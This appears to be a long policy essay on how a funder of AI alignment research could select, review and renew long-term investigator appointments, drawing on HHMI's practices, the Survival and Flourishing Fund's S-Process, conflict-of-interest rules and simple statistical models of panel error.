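It makes sense to pay reviewers, since a proper review takes days, but their pay should not depend on what they recommend. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 percent of the money that donors choose to allocate to them. On the roughly $45 million expected in the first round, this would come to $900,000, or $60,000 each if the fifteen evaluators shared it equally. This rewards evaluators for giving advice that donors want to follow. A panel that may have to tell a funder it chose the wrong person should get a fixed fee.

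### Conflict rules

A funder can publish a conflict-of-interest rule at little expense, and outsiders can then complain if the funder breaks it. The AI Evaluator Forum has such a rule, AEF-1, for organisations that test AI systems. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also reads the rule as lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

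Bak-Coleman is a hostile reader, but most of these gaps would matter for appointments too. A reviewer who is about to apply for a job at the candidate's institute has a stronger reason to be kind than one who left it four years ago. Bak-Coleman also observes that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will let them back in. Reviewers of an alignment appointment could similarly worry about whether they will get the funder's next grant.

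Disclosure alone doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but every extra clause excludes more reviewers. If a stricter definition of a co-author or mentor excluded half of the people at that step instead of a quarter, the number of suitable reviewers would fall from nine to six.

Some funders remove the stake altogether. According to Manifund, when Coefficient Giving and its main backer, Good Ventures, invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate their equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Astralis, a fund based in Britain and Sweden, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Reviewers could similarly agree not to apply to the funder for a few years.

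### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, has tried allocating grants without requiring its evaluators to agree. In its S-Process, each evaluator, called a recommender, states how valuable additional money would be for each applicant. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving a share of money to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks it would be most valuable. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their valuations, and the funders decide how much money to allocate according to each recommender's valuations.

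An applicant therefore needs to convince only one or two recommenders, not a majority. This suits a field in which experts disagree, because a theorist can get money even if most of the recommenders think theory is useless. It also means that a single friend on the panel can be enough. And because the funders choose which recommenders to follow, the recommenders have little independence from them.

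It also suits project grants better than long appointments. Recommendations in the 2026 main round totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, or about $550,000 each. The theorist's seven-year appointment in the earlier budget costs $6.5 million, about a tenth of the round, and funding only part of that would not make her appointment secure. Several recommenders would have to agree to fund her, so they would again be acting much like a committee.

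The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $10–20 million in the main track of its 2026 round, with six recommenders (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). It also planned smaller tracks for fairness and freedom. SFF had expected the freedom track to distribute $2–4 million, but according to Manifund it ended up with $31.22 million, the most of the three. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, joined SFF's usual funder, Jaan Tallinn, for this round.

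On 9 September, Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises SFF's rounds, said that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to handle some applications that the recommenders wanted to fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make, so it can object to a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. For instance, SFC did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

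SFC therefore asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. In earlier messages, it had wrongly described them as able to approve or veto grants, when they could only advise. SFC considers it especially helpful to consult organisations working in the same area as the proposed grant. They know the most about it, but they may also be competing with the applicant for money. The review process was designed to spread power among recommenders, but the administrator chose this second set of reviewers, who had a more obvious conflict of interest.

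One of the recommenders had already complained about more mundane problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which describes a task that was supposed to take 30 hours and took much longer. SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds on each. The author thinks they read none in full, and also lists software faults and poorly prepared recommenders. Another recommender from the round agreed with all of this.

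SFC replied that recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 applications, and that the number of proposals had grown from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. But reviewing 50 applications in 30 hours leaves only 36 minutes for each, far too little to judge seven years of research. Even so, the author rated the funding decisions as moderately good, probably more than half as valuable as those a better system would make with the same money.

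An appointments programme can avoid SFC's main difficulty by deciding in advance who may overrule the reviewers and on what grounds. For example, if the funder will not support people who advocate violence, it should say so before anyone applies. It should also publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice.

### A panel that could work

A funder with about ten investigators could keep a pool of 20 reviewers, ten from alignment and ten from fields such as statistics, computer security and economics. Each case would go to seven of them: three from alignment, three from other fields and a chair who has run scientific reviews elsewhere, perhaps in biomedicine. At most one of the three alignment researchers should work for an AI company. All seven would vote, so the alignment researchers would not have a majority.

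Reviewers should agree not to take the funder's money during a four-year term or for two years afterwards. This is a lot to ask of researchers outside the companies, who have few other funders. On the assumptions in the table, about 22 senior researchers outside the companies neither take the funder's money nor want it. Nearly a quarter of these researchers would have to agree to fill five of the ten alignment places. Those who agree will probably be mostly professors with secure jobs, so the pool will underrepresent independent researchers.

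The recusal rule should exclude any reviewer who, in the past five years, has shared an employer with the candidate, published with her, supervised her or been her student. It should also exclude relatives, close friends, anyone discussing a job with her or her host, and anyone whose own group would receive the money if she lost it. Sharing authorship of a paper with dozens of authors should not count unless the two people worked together directly, because otherwise a few large collaborations could disqualify half the pool. The chair should decide doubtful cases, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts. A recused reviewer should not see the file or attend the discussion.

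On average, six or seven of the ten alignment reviewers would be free to judge any one case, but only one or two of them would know the subject closely. The funder can invite people with conflicts, including the candidate's co-authors and critics, to explain the work in signed opinions. These people would have no vote, and the panel would know what they stood to gain. The panel would weigh their opinions alongside the candidate's research at both appointment and renewal.

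Paying seven people $1,500 a day for six days each would cost $63,000 per case, only about 1 percent of what the theorist costs over seven years.

The funder should let an outside body, such as a national academy, choose the panel's chair, and let the chair choose the reviewer pool. Otherwise the funder can slowly fill the panel with people who agree with it. The funder should also publish the reviewers' names each year. SFF let three of its twelve recommenders stay anonymous in 2025, so outsiders can't check those three for conflicts.

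Capture would be hard to see in any single decision but should show up in the records over several years. One warning sign would be reviewers regularly taking jobs or grants from the funder soon after their two-year wait ends. Another would be a panel that renews nearly everyone from one school and rejects most others, although with only a few reviews a year this could easily happen by chance. Counting recusals is a quicker check. If the assumptions above are roughly right, about three of the ten alignment reviewers should have to step aside in a typical case, so a panel that reports almost no conflicts is probably not looking for them.

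## Choosing whom to appoint

Even a panel without conflicts of interest has to compare people with very different records. HHMI has a long-established way of doing this for biologists, and most of it would work in alignment. But HHMI can assume that its applicants have faculty posts and national grants, and many alignment researchers have neither.

### How HHMI narrows the field

HHMI rejects most applicants based on their written applications. In one round described in *Our People*, a column from the American Society for Cell Biology, 894 scientists applied, 59 became semifinalists and 26 were appointed. The first stage eliminated 93 percent of applicants, and HHMI then appointed 44 percent of the semifinalists.

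The first round of selection relies mostly on the candidates' visible records. Azoulay and colleagues, who interviewed senior HHMI administrators, found that judges in the 1990s favoured candidates with NIH grants because they saw the grants as a sign that someone could manage a laboratory. The judges also wanted evidence that a candidate was independent of her mentor. She needed her own research agenda and a "big hit", meaning a high-impact paper without the mentor as an author. Biologists often train for years in a well-known laboratory, and a paper from that time may owe more to the head of the laboratory than to them.

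The next step is to read candidates' work closely. For its 2013 competition, HHMI asked for five papers, each with a paragraph on its significance, and up to 3,000 words on current and planned research. It asked for reference letters only at the semifinal stage, and then only two. According to *How HHMI Evaluates Science* (Stern, 2019), HHMI ignores how many papers a person has published, where they appeared and how much research money the person has. UC Davis reports that HHMI also bans journal names from applications and slides. Grants still affect who can enter, however. The 2024 round required an active national grant with an initial term of at least three years, according to the UH Foundation.

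Semifinalists then give a recorded 15-minute talk, followed by an interview with a three-minute presentation and seven to ten minutes of questions, according to *Grants 360°*, a Johns Hopkins University guide. The reviewers come from many fields, so how candidates present their work matters. Theanne Griffith, a neuroscientist, told the UC Davis workshop that she failed to reach the final of HHMI's early-career competition on her first try and later won with largely the same ideas after organising them better.

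An alignment panel made up partly of outsiders would also be too easily swayed by a well-organised talk. A panel member who has read the candidate's work closely could explain it to the others before the interview, so that no one is rejected just for being a poor speaker.

### The deletion test

HHMI also applies what it calls the deletion test, asking whether someone else would have answered the same scientific questions at about the same time if the candidate did not exist. If so, the appointment adds little, however good the candidate's papers are. Griffith had heard that HHMI looks for either someone at the very top of an established area or someone doing something nobody else does. Siobhan Brady tried out her answer to the deletion test on colleagues inside and outside her field and rewrote whatever failed to convince them.

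Candidates can pass this test for the bad reason that nobody else thought the work worth doing. An alignment panel should therefore ask how much later the result would have come without the candidate, and then what the field would have lost by waiting. If several teams were already planning the same experiment on a public model, the delay might be three months. An unusual theory of corrigibility might never have been developed by anyone else, but the panel would still have to decide whether the field would have lost anything without it.

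Reviewers can only guess how long the work would be delayed without the candidate, but they can look for evidence in her record. If other groups published similar results within months of her last three papers, they would probably do so again. Work that AI agents can soon do will also fail the test, so the test should favour people who choose good problems over people who solve them quickly.

### Who gets to apply

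When HHMI relied on universities to nominate candidates, each university could nominate only a limited number, so a scientist whose university preferred someone else could not compete. HHMI's first general competition with direct applications drew 1,070 applicants, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHMI Selects 56 of the Nation's Top Scientists*. The 56 winners came from 31 institutions, seven of which had never had an HHMI investigator.

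The change brought in a wider range of institutions but may not have brought in a wider range of people. Fourteen of the 56 winners, or 25 percent, were women. Azoulay and colleagues studied investigators who had all come through nomination, and about 37 percent of them were women. The groups are small and more than a decade apart, so this is weak evidence.

Alignment researchers should be able to apply directly, because no institution would nominate an independent researcher and a company is unlikely to nominate staff it wants to keep. But people with secure company jobs may never think of applying, so the funder should also let anyone suggest a name and should write to promising people itself.

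An alignment program also can't be as selective as HHMI, which had about 34 applicants per place in its round of 894. At that ratio, ten alignment appointments would need about 340 applicants, nearly three times the 120 senior researchers assumed earlier for the whole field. With perhaps 60 serious applicants, the panel doesn't need a severe first cut, and someone can read at least one piece of each applicant's work.

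### What can replace a journal record

HHMI's rules for judging papers suit alignment research. According to Stern, the five papers a candidate chooses must be public but need not have appeared in a journal. An alignment funder could ask for five pieces of public work in any form, including forum posts, code and evaluations.

The best sign of quality is probably that other people have built on the work. Citations and forum votes partly measure popularity, so the panel should find a team that has used the candidate's method and has no ties to her. It should ask that team what they would have done without the method.

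Predictions are useful for judging theorists, whose work may have few users. *Why I funded PIBBSS* discusses a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into alignment. In the comments below it, Nora Ammann, who co-founded the fellowship, argues that theorists can't easily tell from theory alone whether they are making progress, and that testable predictions about real systems help. In the same discussion, Adam Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin or Shannon describing their work as dependent on quick feedback from present-day systems. A panel should give a theorist a lot of credit for a dated prediction that came true, but it shouldn't reject her because nobody has been able to test her predictions yet.

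Public corrections show how a candidate treats evidence against her own ideas. Reviewers should read one to see whether she found the error herself and whether her later work changed. Counting corrections would be a mistake, since careless people have more to correct.

Former trainees can tell the panel what a candidate is like to work for. In its early-career competition, HHMI may base the first cut on how applicants run their laboratories, before anyone reads the science. Few alignment researchers have had doctoral students, but many have supervised people on short fellowships. The panel can ask those people what they learned and what they are working on now.

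Teamwork makes it hard to judge how independent a candidate is. A paper with 40 authors is little evidence about any one of them, and the equivalent of a biologist's mentor may be a team leader at a company. The panel could ask for one piece of work on a question the candidate chose herself, and then ask two co-authors separately who did what. Their answers will tend to be too kind. In a passage quoted by Nintil, Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, explained that people who recommend a candidate hide faults because they assume the other candidates' backers will do the same. Specific questions, such as which part of a project the co-author would not have trusted her with, may get franker answers.

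Unpublished company work is the hardest to assess. The company might let two panel members read it under a confidentiality agreement. If not, the funder could pay the candidate for a two-week trial in which she criticises an existing research agenda and proposes a way to test it. PIBBSS uses similar work trials to choose its fellows. A trial shows how someone thinks, but not whether she can finish a three-year project.

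The choice is still hard. The donor in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, who helps run the MATS programme, gave $25,000 but admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts.

### Proven researchers and early bets

HHMI has mostly appointed scientists around the time of their tenure decision, when judges can separate their work from their mentors'. Azoulay and colleagues note that expected performance varies more among early-career prize winners, whom juries choose at the start of their independent careers. About a third of the 73 HHMI investigators they studied became members of the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4.1 percent of the prize winners. The appointment itself may have helped the investigators get elected, as may the fact that existing members, many of them HHMI investigators, elect the new ones. Still, waiting surely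 makes it easier to choose well.

HHMI has also appointed younger scientists. In 2008, it opened a $300 million competition for people in the second to sixth year of a faculty post, offering six-year appointments that it would not renew (Zielinska, 2008, *HHMI unveils early career appointments*). HHMI chose 50 people. The fixed term limited its commitment to any disappointing appointee to six years.

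If the funder declines to renew the senior theorist in the earlier budget and pays for a full phase-out, her appointment costs $8.3 million. Suppose that an early-career appointment costs $400,000 a year for four years, plus a fifth year at the same rate as the phase-out. That is $2 million, so four unsuccessful early-career appointments would cost about as much as one unsuccessful senior appointment. If the senior candidate has a 60 percent chance of doing work that deserves renewal, the four early-career candidates would need only a 15 percent chance each to produce as many successes on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for early-career appointments, because a successful early-career researcher will have done fewer years of mature work and will then need a longer appointment.

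The funder may never notice that a senior researcher was the wrong choice, because that person will usually produce seven years of competent papers that someone else would have written. An early-career researcher who was the wrong choice may produce almost nothing, which is easier to spot but worse for the researcher, who may not get a second chance.

Early appointments probably matter most for people whom *Why I funded PIBBSS* calls "connectors". They link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. But they can take years to develop, and few employers seek them, whereas someone who already has a strong record is more likely to find support elsewhere. A programme with ten places might give three or four to early-career researchers, which at these prices would use a small part of the budget.

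### Lineage and clusters

Critics have long accused HHMI of favouring insiders. Kreeger's *Hughes Biomedical Funding A Mixed Blessing, Some Say* reported complaints that the programme fostered an unhealthy elitism. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Montanari that the vast majority of HHMI investigators had trained with another investigator.

Miller gave no figures, but success does recur in the same laboratories. The 73 investigators in the study by Azoulay and colleagues trained an average of 1.13 future winners of early-career prizes, against 0.23 for the comparison group. Favouritism could explain this, but so could better training, or the best students choosing the best-known laboratories. HHMI's process does leave some room for favouritism because, according to *Grants 360°*, current investigators often review the initial applications. An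 alignment funder should not have its own investigators do the initial review.

HHMI's money is also concentrated in a few universities. Nine institutions had 131 investigators between them in December 2024, according to The Transmitter's *HHMI investigators* (2024). Stanford had 22 and Berkeley 21, while 20 institutions had one each.

That month, two investigators said that HHMI had told a staff meeting about a plan to change this. The next competition, due in late 2025, would be open only to institutions with at most one current investigator, which would have ruled out Harvard, Stanford and Princeton. HHMI confirmed only that the competition would have a "new focus". It appears to have dropped or postponed the plan. UC Davis lists the next competition for September 2027, and HHMI's current eligibility summary mentions no limit on institutions, although the full rules could still include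 one.

Defenders reply that outstanding scientists are clustered. *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* (Hoel, 2024) cites an analysis in which 702 of 736 Nobel laureates belong to one connected academic family. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because supervisors have supervisors of their own, and with a broad enough definition of mentoring, most groups of scientists will eventually connect.

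Better evidence comes from a 1972 study by Cole and Cole, which Nintil reviews. They examined the references in the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists. Sixty percent of the citations went to researchers in the top nine departments, which had 21 percent of all physicists. Cole and Cole suggested that physics might progress just as fast with fewer physicists. Critics answered that reference lists leave out much of the work a paper depends on, and that luck and fame could produce the same concentration.

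One of the Coles later changed his mind. With Meyer, he studied a period in which American physics departments hired more assistant professors and then fewer. The share of new hires whose work was later cited hardly changed, so the larger cohorts produced more good physicists. The best work may well have come from a few departments, but the field's departments had not run out of capable people to hire.

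An alignment funder should therefore expect strong candidates to come disproportionately from a few groups, and a cap like the one HHMI considered would exclude some of them. But the funder has no reason to treat a well-known employer or mentor as evidence in itself. It can leave both names off the summaries that reviewers see in the first round, though reviewers will sometimes guess them.

### Three candidates

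Suppose a funder has one place left and three invented candidates.

| Step | Theorist | Experimenter | Company researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible record | Four long papers in six years, two of them on a forum; no faculty post | 22 papers in five years; university post | Three papers with about 40 authors each; best work unpublished |
| Independence | Chose her own problem and worked alone | Former supervisor is on half the papers | Led five people, but the company set the goals |
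| Major result | A proof about when a system will accept correction, which two other groups have extended | A widely used test for hidden goals, built without the supervisor | A monitoring system that colleagues credit to her |
| Deletion test | Nobody else was close | Two groups were about six months behind | Unclear |
| Reading and talk | Excellent paper, confusing talk | Clear talk, plans more of the same | Strong answers, but she can't disclose much |

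An initial screening by number of papers would keep only the experimenter. If reviewers instead read each candidate's best work, the theorist would pass easily, and the company researcher would pass if reviewers accepted her colleagues' word for now.

The panel would disagree about whether the theorist's work matters. Some alignment reviewers would call her proof central to the field, while others would say its assumptions never hold for real systems. Neither reviewers from other fields nor another interview could settle that disagreement.

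Everyone would agree that the experimenter's work is good, but they would disagree about whether an appointment would change what he does. His plans suggest it wouldn't, and Neil Hunter, the UC Davis investigator, warned applicants against proposing more of the same with more people. The experimenter should probably get a project grant instead.

The panel's doubts about the company researcher are mostly about facts, and the funder can pay to settle them by asking the company for access to her reports, interviewing former colleagues and running a trial. It should do so before the panel votes, because otherwise cautious reviewers will mark her down for secrecy she did not choose.

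### When to draw lots

Suppose the checks confirm what the company researcher's colleagues said, and all seven panel members give her 7 out of 10. Four give the theorist 10 and three give her 3, so her average is also 7. The funder should not use a lottery to break this tie, because every reviewer clearly prefers one of the two. The reviewers disagree about what the field needs, and the funder should decide that question openly. If its other investigators are all experimenters, for example, it has a good reason to take the theorist.

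A lottery is easier to defend when the panel agrees that several people would be good appointments and the gaps between their scores are smaller than the panel's inconsistency. Suppose reviewers' scores for the same candidate have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With seven reviewers, the difference between two candidates' averages then has a standard error of about 0.8. If one candidate leads by 0.4 points, the probability that she is really the better one is about 69 percent, assuming the panel had no reason to favour either beforehand. If she leads by two points, the probability is about 99 percent, and it would be foolish to use a lottery.

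Even at 69 percent, a lottery gives up some information. In return, it prevents the panel from settling close calls by familiarity, when a candidate's mentor or university could easily sway the decision. A candidate who loses can also truthfully tell the next funder that she lost a draw and not a judgement of her work, which matters a lot in a field with so few funders. The losers of a draw also make a fair comparison group for anyone studying the programme.

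Weaver advised appointing only people of unquestioned excellence and treating any hesitation as a no, so he would have objected to drawing lots among middling candidates. A funder can follow this advice and still use a lottery if it sets the standard first, leaves places empty when too few people meet it, and draws lots only when too many do. It should announce the standard and the margin that counts as a tie before the panel starts scoring. Otherwise, a reviewer with a favourite just below the cutoff will be tempted to argue for a wider margin.

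## Reviewing a record when researchers disagree about progress

A funder must decide whether to renew an appointment after about six years. In alignment, this decision may be no easier than the original selection, even though the panel can by then read the work the investigator has done. Reviewers can agree on every fact in her record and still disagree about whether it amounts to progress.

### HHMI's renewal review

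HHMI sets the date of a review well in advance, with eighteen months' notice in an example in its phase-out policy. According to Stern, the panel receives a research report, five annotated papers (also required at appointment), and an account of mentoring and service. The investigator also gives a talk on past work and future plans and takes questions before the panel advises HHMI's leadership.

Neil Hunter told the UC Davis workshop that his recent renewal narrative was six pages, with 203 citations to show that he knew the field and who had contributed what. HHMI also asked him for specific examples of difficult situations with trainees, such as a conflict over authorship. Theanne Griffith believes investigators submit revised preprints at renewal, so the panel doesn't have to consider a journal's assessment of the work.

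Some reviewers serve for a long time and others join for particular cases. HHMI evaluates the reviewers too. An alignment funder could do this by checking, some years later, whose judgements had held up.

HHMI investigators can succeed in different ways. Stern's list of what HHMI looks for includes deep biological studies, new areas of inquiry, new tools, and links between basic biology and human health, and an investigator needs only "some combination" of the listed items. Someone can pass by building microscopes or by discovering how cells repair DNA. This works because most biologists would recognise either as an achievement.

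In a passage that Nintil quotes, Azoulay and colleagues report that investigators see the first review as lax. They think reviewers are more interested in whether an investigator has started projects with uncertain payoffs than in what the investigator has achieved. The data supported this impression, since the result of the second review depended much more on performance than the result of the first.

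The renewal rate of more than 80 percent comes second-hand from Nintil. Neither Stern's slides nor HHMI's phase-out policy gives a rate. The figure is plausible. With five-year terms, a two-year phase-out and an 80 percent chance of passing each review, 49 percent of investigators would have left within 17 years, which roughly matches Nintil's median of 16 years of support. But pass rates could differ widely between reviews. If equal numbers faced each review, pass rates of 90 percent at the first and 70 percent at the second would also average 80 percent. And if investigators who expect to fail leave beforehand, the rate among those who stay for the review makes the appointment look safer than it is.

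### Four views of progress

Some alignment researchers think the field can't get far until it has better theory. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021), which he has updated several times, starts with clearing up basic confusions about agency. Dovetail, which works on the theory of agents, has a similar aim. For these researchers, progress means a definition or theorem that makes a vague worry exact, and a better score on a current model is at most a by-product.

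Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued nearly the opposite in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team wanted to check its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for the real goal. Reviewers can count results on proxy tasks, but those results can mislead them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index but were 17 points apart when people graded their work by hand.

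A third group looks at whether AI developers use the research. The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar approach when it scores proposals for actionability. But researchers can disagree about whether even a method that every developer adopts counts as progress. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how to train a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours, and OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT. Critics argue that it mainly made AI products easier to sell and sped up the race to build them. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but the disagreement continues.

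The most pessimistic view is that most current work will not carry over to much stronger systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to escape human control, and will get no second attempt if those methods fail on a stronger one. When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first grants, it gave a milder warning that methods that work on today's models might not work in the future. A reviewer who takes the pessimistic view seriously will want a reason to expect that a method will still work on much stronger systems, and will also value proof that a popular method won't.

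Many researchers hold some mixture of these views, but the differences are large enough to decide a renewal. Take the investigator who gave up on reverse-engineering in her second year. Suppose she submits these five pieces of work:

1. A public account of why the reverse-engineering failed.
2. A probe that catches 85 percent of the hidden goals that testers plant in models, when the best earlier tool caught 60 percent.
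3. A version of the probe for an AI company, which ran it before two releases and then stopped.
4. A mathematical definition of a hidden goal, which one group of theorists has extended.
5. A paper showing that the probe catches only 55 percent of planted goals in the newest models.

| What the reviewer looks for | Main point in her favour | Main point against her | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|---|
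| Better theory | The definition | She spent most of the term on tools | Against, narrowly |
| Measured gains | The rise from 60 to 85 percent | The later fall to 55 percent | For |
| Use by developers | The company's two releases | The company stopped using the probe | For |
| Work that will carry over | The paper on the newest models | Her main tool stopped working | Could go either way |

None of these reviewers has misread the record. If the panel averages their scores, she will get the same middling score as someone whose work they all found mediocre. It would be better for each reviewer to give two scores, one for whether the work is sound and one for whether it matters. Reviewers from statistics or computer security can contribute fully to the first score. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether the work matters, so the funder needs to decide in advance what will count.

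### Standards that rival schools might accept

The simplest option is for the investigator to write down at the start the questions she hopes to answer, and for the panel to judge later whether she answered them. This lets a theorist be judged on theoretical questions, but it also rewards people for asking easy questions, or questions so vague that almost any result answers them. A fixed list would turn the appointment back into a project grant, so she should be free to change it at any time by adding a dated note with her reasons. At the review, those notes would show whether she dropped reverse-engineering, for example, because of evidence or because it had become tedious.

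Use of an investigator's work by rival schools is harder to fake than support from allies. If an experimenter who thinks theory is mostly a waste of time adopts a theorist's definition because it improved an experiment, the panel learns more than it would from ten citations by the theorist's friends. An investigator could still try to game this standard by making a convenient tool that everyone uses and nobody learns much from, or by finding a "rival" who is really an ally. The standard is also slow, because good theory may take more than seven years to reach people who dislike theory.

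Citations are a poor substitute for evidence of use, because the appointment itself attracts them. In *The HHMI Bump*, Grant describes a study that compared more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators with an equal number of other papers. Papers the investigators published just before their appointment received 12 percent more citations than expected. The appointment couldn't have improved papers that were already in print, so the extra citations probably came from the investigators' new status. The effect was stronger in new areas of research, so it may be strong in alignment too. A panel that counted citations would partly be treating the funder's decision to appoint someone as evidence that the decision was right.

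An investigator could also register forecasts at the start of the term. She could look good by predicting only what everyone already expects, so the funder can ask a few outsiders to forecast the same events and compare her scores with theirs. Each score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose she gives a 70 percent chance that probes trained on one generation of models will fail on the next, and the outsiders give 30 percent. If the probes fail, she scores 0.09 and they score 0.49. If she gives 97 percent to something the outsiders put at 95 percent, her score can be only slightly better than theirs.

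A handful of forecasts proves little. Suppose she makes five like the one about probes but has no special insight, so each has a 30 percent chance of coming true, as the outsiders expect. She would still beat them on at least three of the five about 16 percent of the time. She might also neglect good work unrelated to her forecasts, or help bring about the events she forecast.

Well-documented failures deserve some credit because they save other people time. HHMI partly allows for this by considering in its first review whether investigators took risks. But if the standard is too low, the easiest way to earn credit is to try something hopeless and write it up well. The panel should ask whether competent people had expected the idea to work, and whether anyone changed their plans after reading about the failure. The investigator's paper on why reverse-engineering failed would pass if another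 group had dropped a similar project because of it.

### Prizes for finished work

Retroactive prizes reward work after it is finished, so the judges don't have to predict how it will turn out. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages at Lightcone Infrastructure, began awarding them in July 2026. Researchers don't apply for the prizes. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms watches forums and preprint servers for good work from that year and invites people to send him suggestions. Manifund reports that the fund had awarded $75,000 in prizes by the end of September and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. The fund also makes ordinary grants, and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

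The $75,000 would fund the theorist's group in the earlier budget for about a month, and a researcher can't hire a postdoc with money from a prize she might win later. Prizes are more useful to a renewal panel as evidence, because someone outside the panel has read the finished work and awarded money for it.

That evidence is only as reliable as the judge. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms describes himself as the fund's sole manager and a newcomer to grantmaking, though he has long experience as an alignment researcher. People who want a prize can learn his tastes and write for them. According to the announcement, for example, work that paints too rosy a picture of corrigibility is less likely to get money, because it could create a false sense of security. The worry is reasonable, but the rule gives someone whose result really is encouraging a reason to make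 it sound gloomier.

Harms tries to reward people who disagree with him. He welcomes rival accounts of corrigibility and has set aside some prize money for a critic of the idea. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, one reader argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good, because humanity isn't on track to solve the problem of what the people in charge of a corrigible AI would do with it. A reviewer who believed this would consider an excellent paper on corrigibility worse than a bad one. Harms replied that he could imagine giving a prize for a good argument of this kind.

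### LessWrong's yearly review

Alignment researchers already have one regular review of past work. LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's theory first appears, has held it every year since 2019. Members nominate posts roughly one to two years old, write about how well they have held up, and then vote. Each voter has a limited number of points, and each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the last, so an enthusiastic minority can't easily push a favourite to the top.

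The written reviews would be more useful to a renewal panel than the ranking. Authors sometimes review their own posts and explain what they now think they got wrong, which is useful to know at both appointment and renewal. The ranking comes from one online community, whose members may remember a vivid phrase better than a careful proof. Authors can write to be memorable, or ask their friends to vote. One or two years is also a short time to judge foundational work, and research published elsewhere may never enter the vote.

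### Choosing the standard in advance

Renewing anyone who does well by at least one standard, as HHMI's "some combination" seems to allow, gives a mediocre record several chances to pass. If the record has a 30 percent chance of impressing the panel under each of four standards, and the chances are independent, it has a 76 percent chance of passing at least one.

The funder could instead publish a list of standards it accepts and have the investigator choose one by the end of her third year. The mediocre record's chance then falls back to 30 percent. By then she knows what kind of work she is doing but not how most of it will turn out. The investigator with the probe would probably choose measured gains. A theorist on the panel could still vote against her for badly designed tests, but not for failing to prove a theorem.

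The researcher may choose whichever standard looks easiest, so a funder that thinks use by developers is a poor sign of progress should leave it off the list rather than accept it in year three and object in year six.

### How often a panel will drop the wrong person

Even with an agreed standard, panels make mistakes. The table assumes reviewers' scores and investigators' true merit both follow bell curves. A correlation of 1 between them means the panel ranks everyone perfectly, and 0 means its scores are unrelated to merit. The second and third columns show what happens if the funder drops the lowest-scoring fifth of investigators.

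| Correlation between score and merit | Dropped, but not in the true lowest fifth | Dropped, but better than the typical investigator | Share worth replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 10% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, 56 percent of the people the funder drops don't belong in the lowest fifth. This figure overstates the problem because it counts dropping someone who belongs just above the line as a mistake. The average true merit of those dropped is still 0.7 standard deviations below the mean, so replacing them all would improve the programme if newcomers are as good on average as the people the funder appointed before.

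But replacing the theorist means a two-year phase-out that costs about $1.8 million, or 28 percent of the price of another seven-year term. Suppose that cost is worth paying only if the panel's best estimate puts her true merit at least 0.6 standard deviations below average. The panel should shrink its scores towards the average to allow for error. If the correlation between scores and true merit is 0.5, it should halve them, so she would have to score at least 1.2 standard deviations below average to be replaced. Only 12 percent of investigators would score that badly. At a correlation of 0.3, only 2 percent would score badly enough to be replaced.

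A funder that doesn't trust its panel much should therefore renew nearly everyone. If HHMI drops somewhat under a fifth of its investigators, an alignment funder should probably drop fewer, at least until it has evidence that its reviewers can tell good records from bad ones. The threshold of 0.6 is a guess, but a noisier panel should be more lenient at any threshold below the average.

The same reasoning supports HHMI's practice of making the first review gentle and the second stricter. If the errors in the two reviews are unrelated and the investigator's merit stays the same, averaging the scores raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.63, and the share worth replacing rises from 12 to 17 percent. However, someone appointed in 2027 would not reach a second review until about 2040.

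An alignment funder can get a second opinion sooner by asking another panel to review anyone the first panel wants to drop, without telling it the first result. By the earlier estimate, a panel costs $63,000, which is little compared with a phase-out. If each panel's ratings correlate 0.5 with true merit and the panels' errors are unrelated, their ratings would correlate only 0.25 with each other. Much closer agreement could mean that both panels are good, or that both come from the same school of thought and share its prejudices, in which case the second opinion adds little.

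The phase-out protects investigators the funder drops by mistake and gives the funder time to discover the mistake. At a correlation of 0.5, about a fifth of those dropped are better than the typical investigator. HHMI's phase-out can't be renewed, but an alignment funder could allow one fresh review if an important result arrived in the first year. It should allow this only for new results, or investigators would ask for a second hearing instead of looking for another job.

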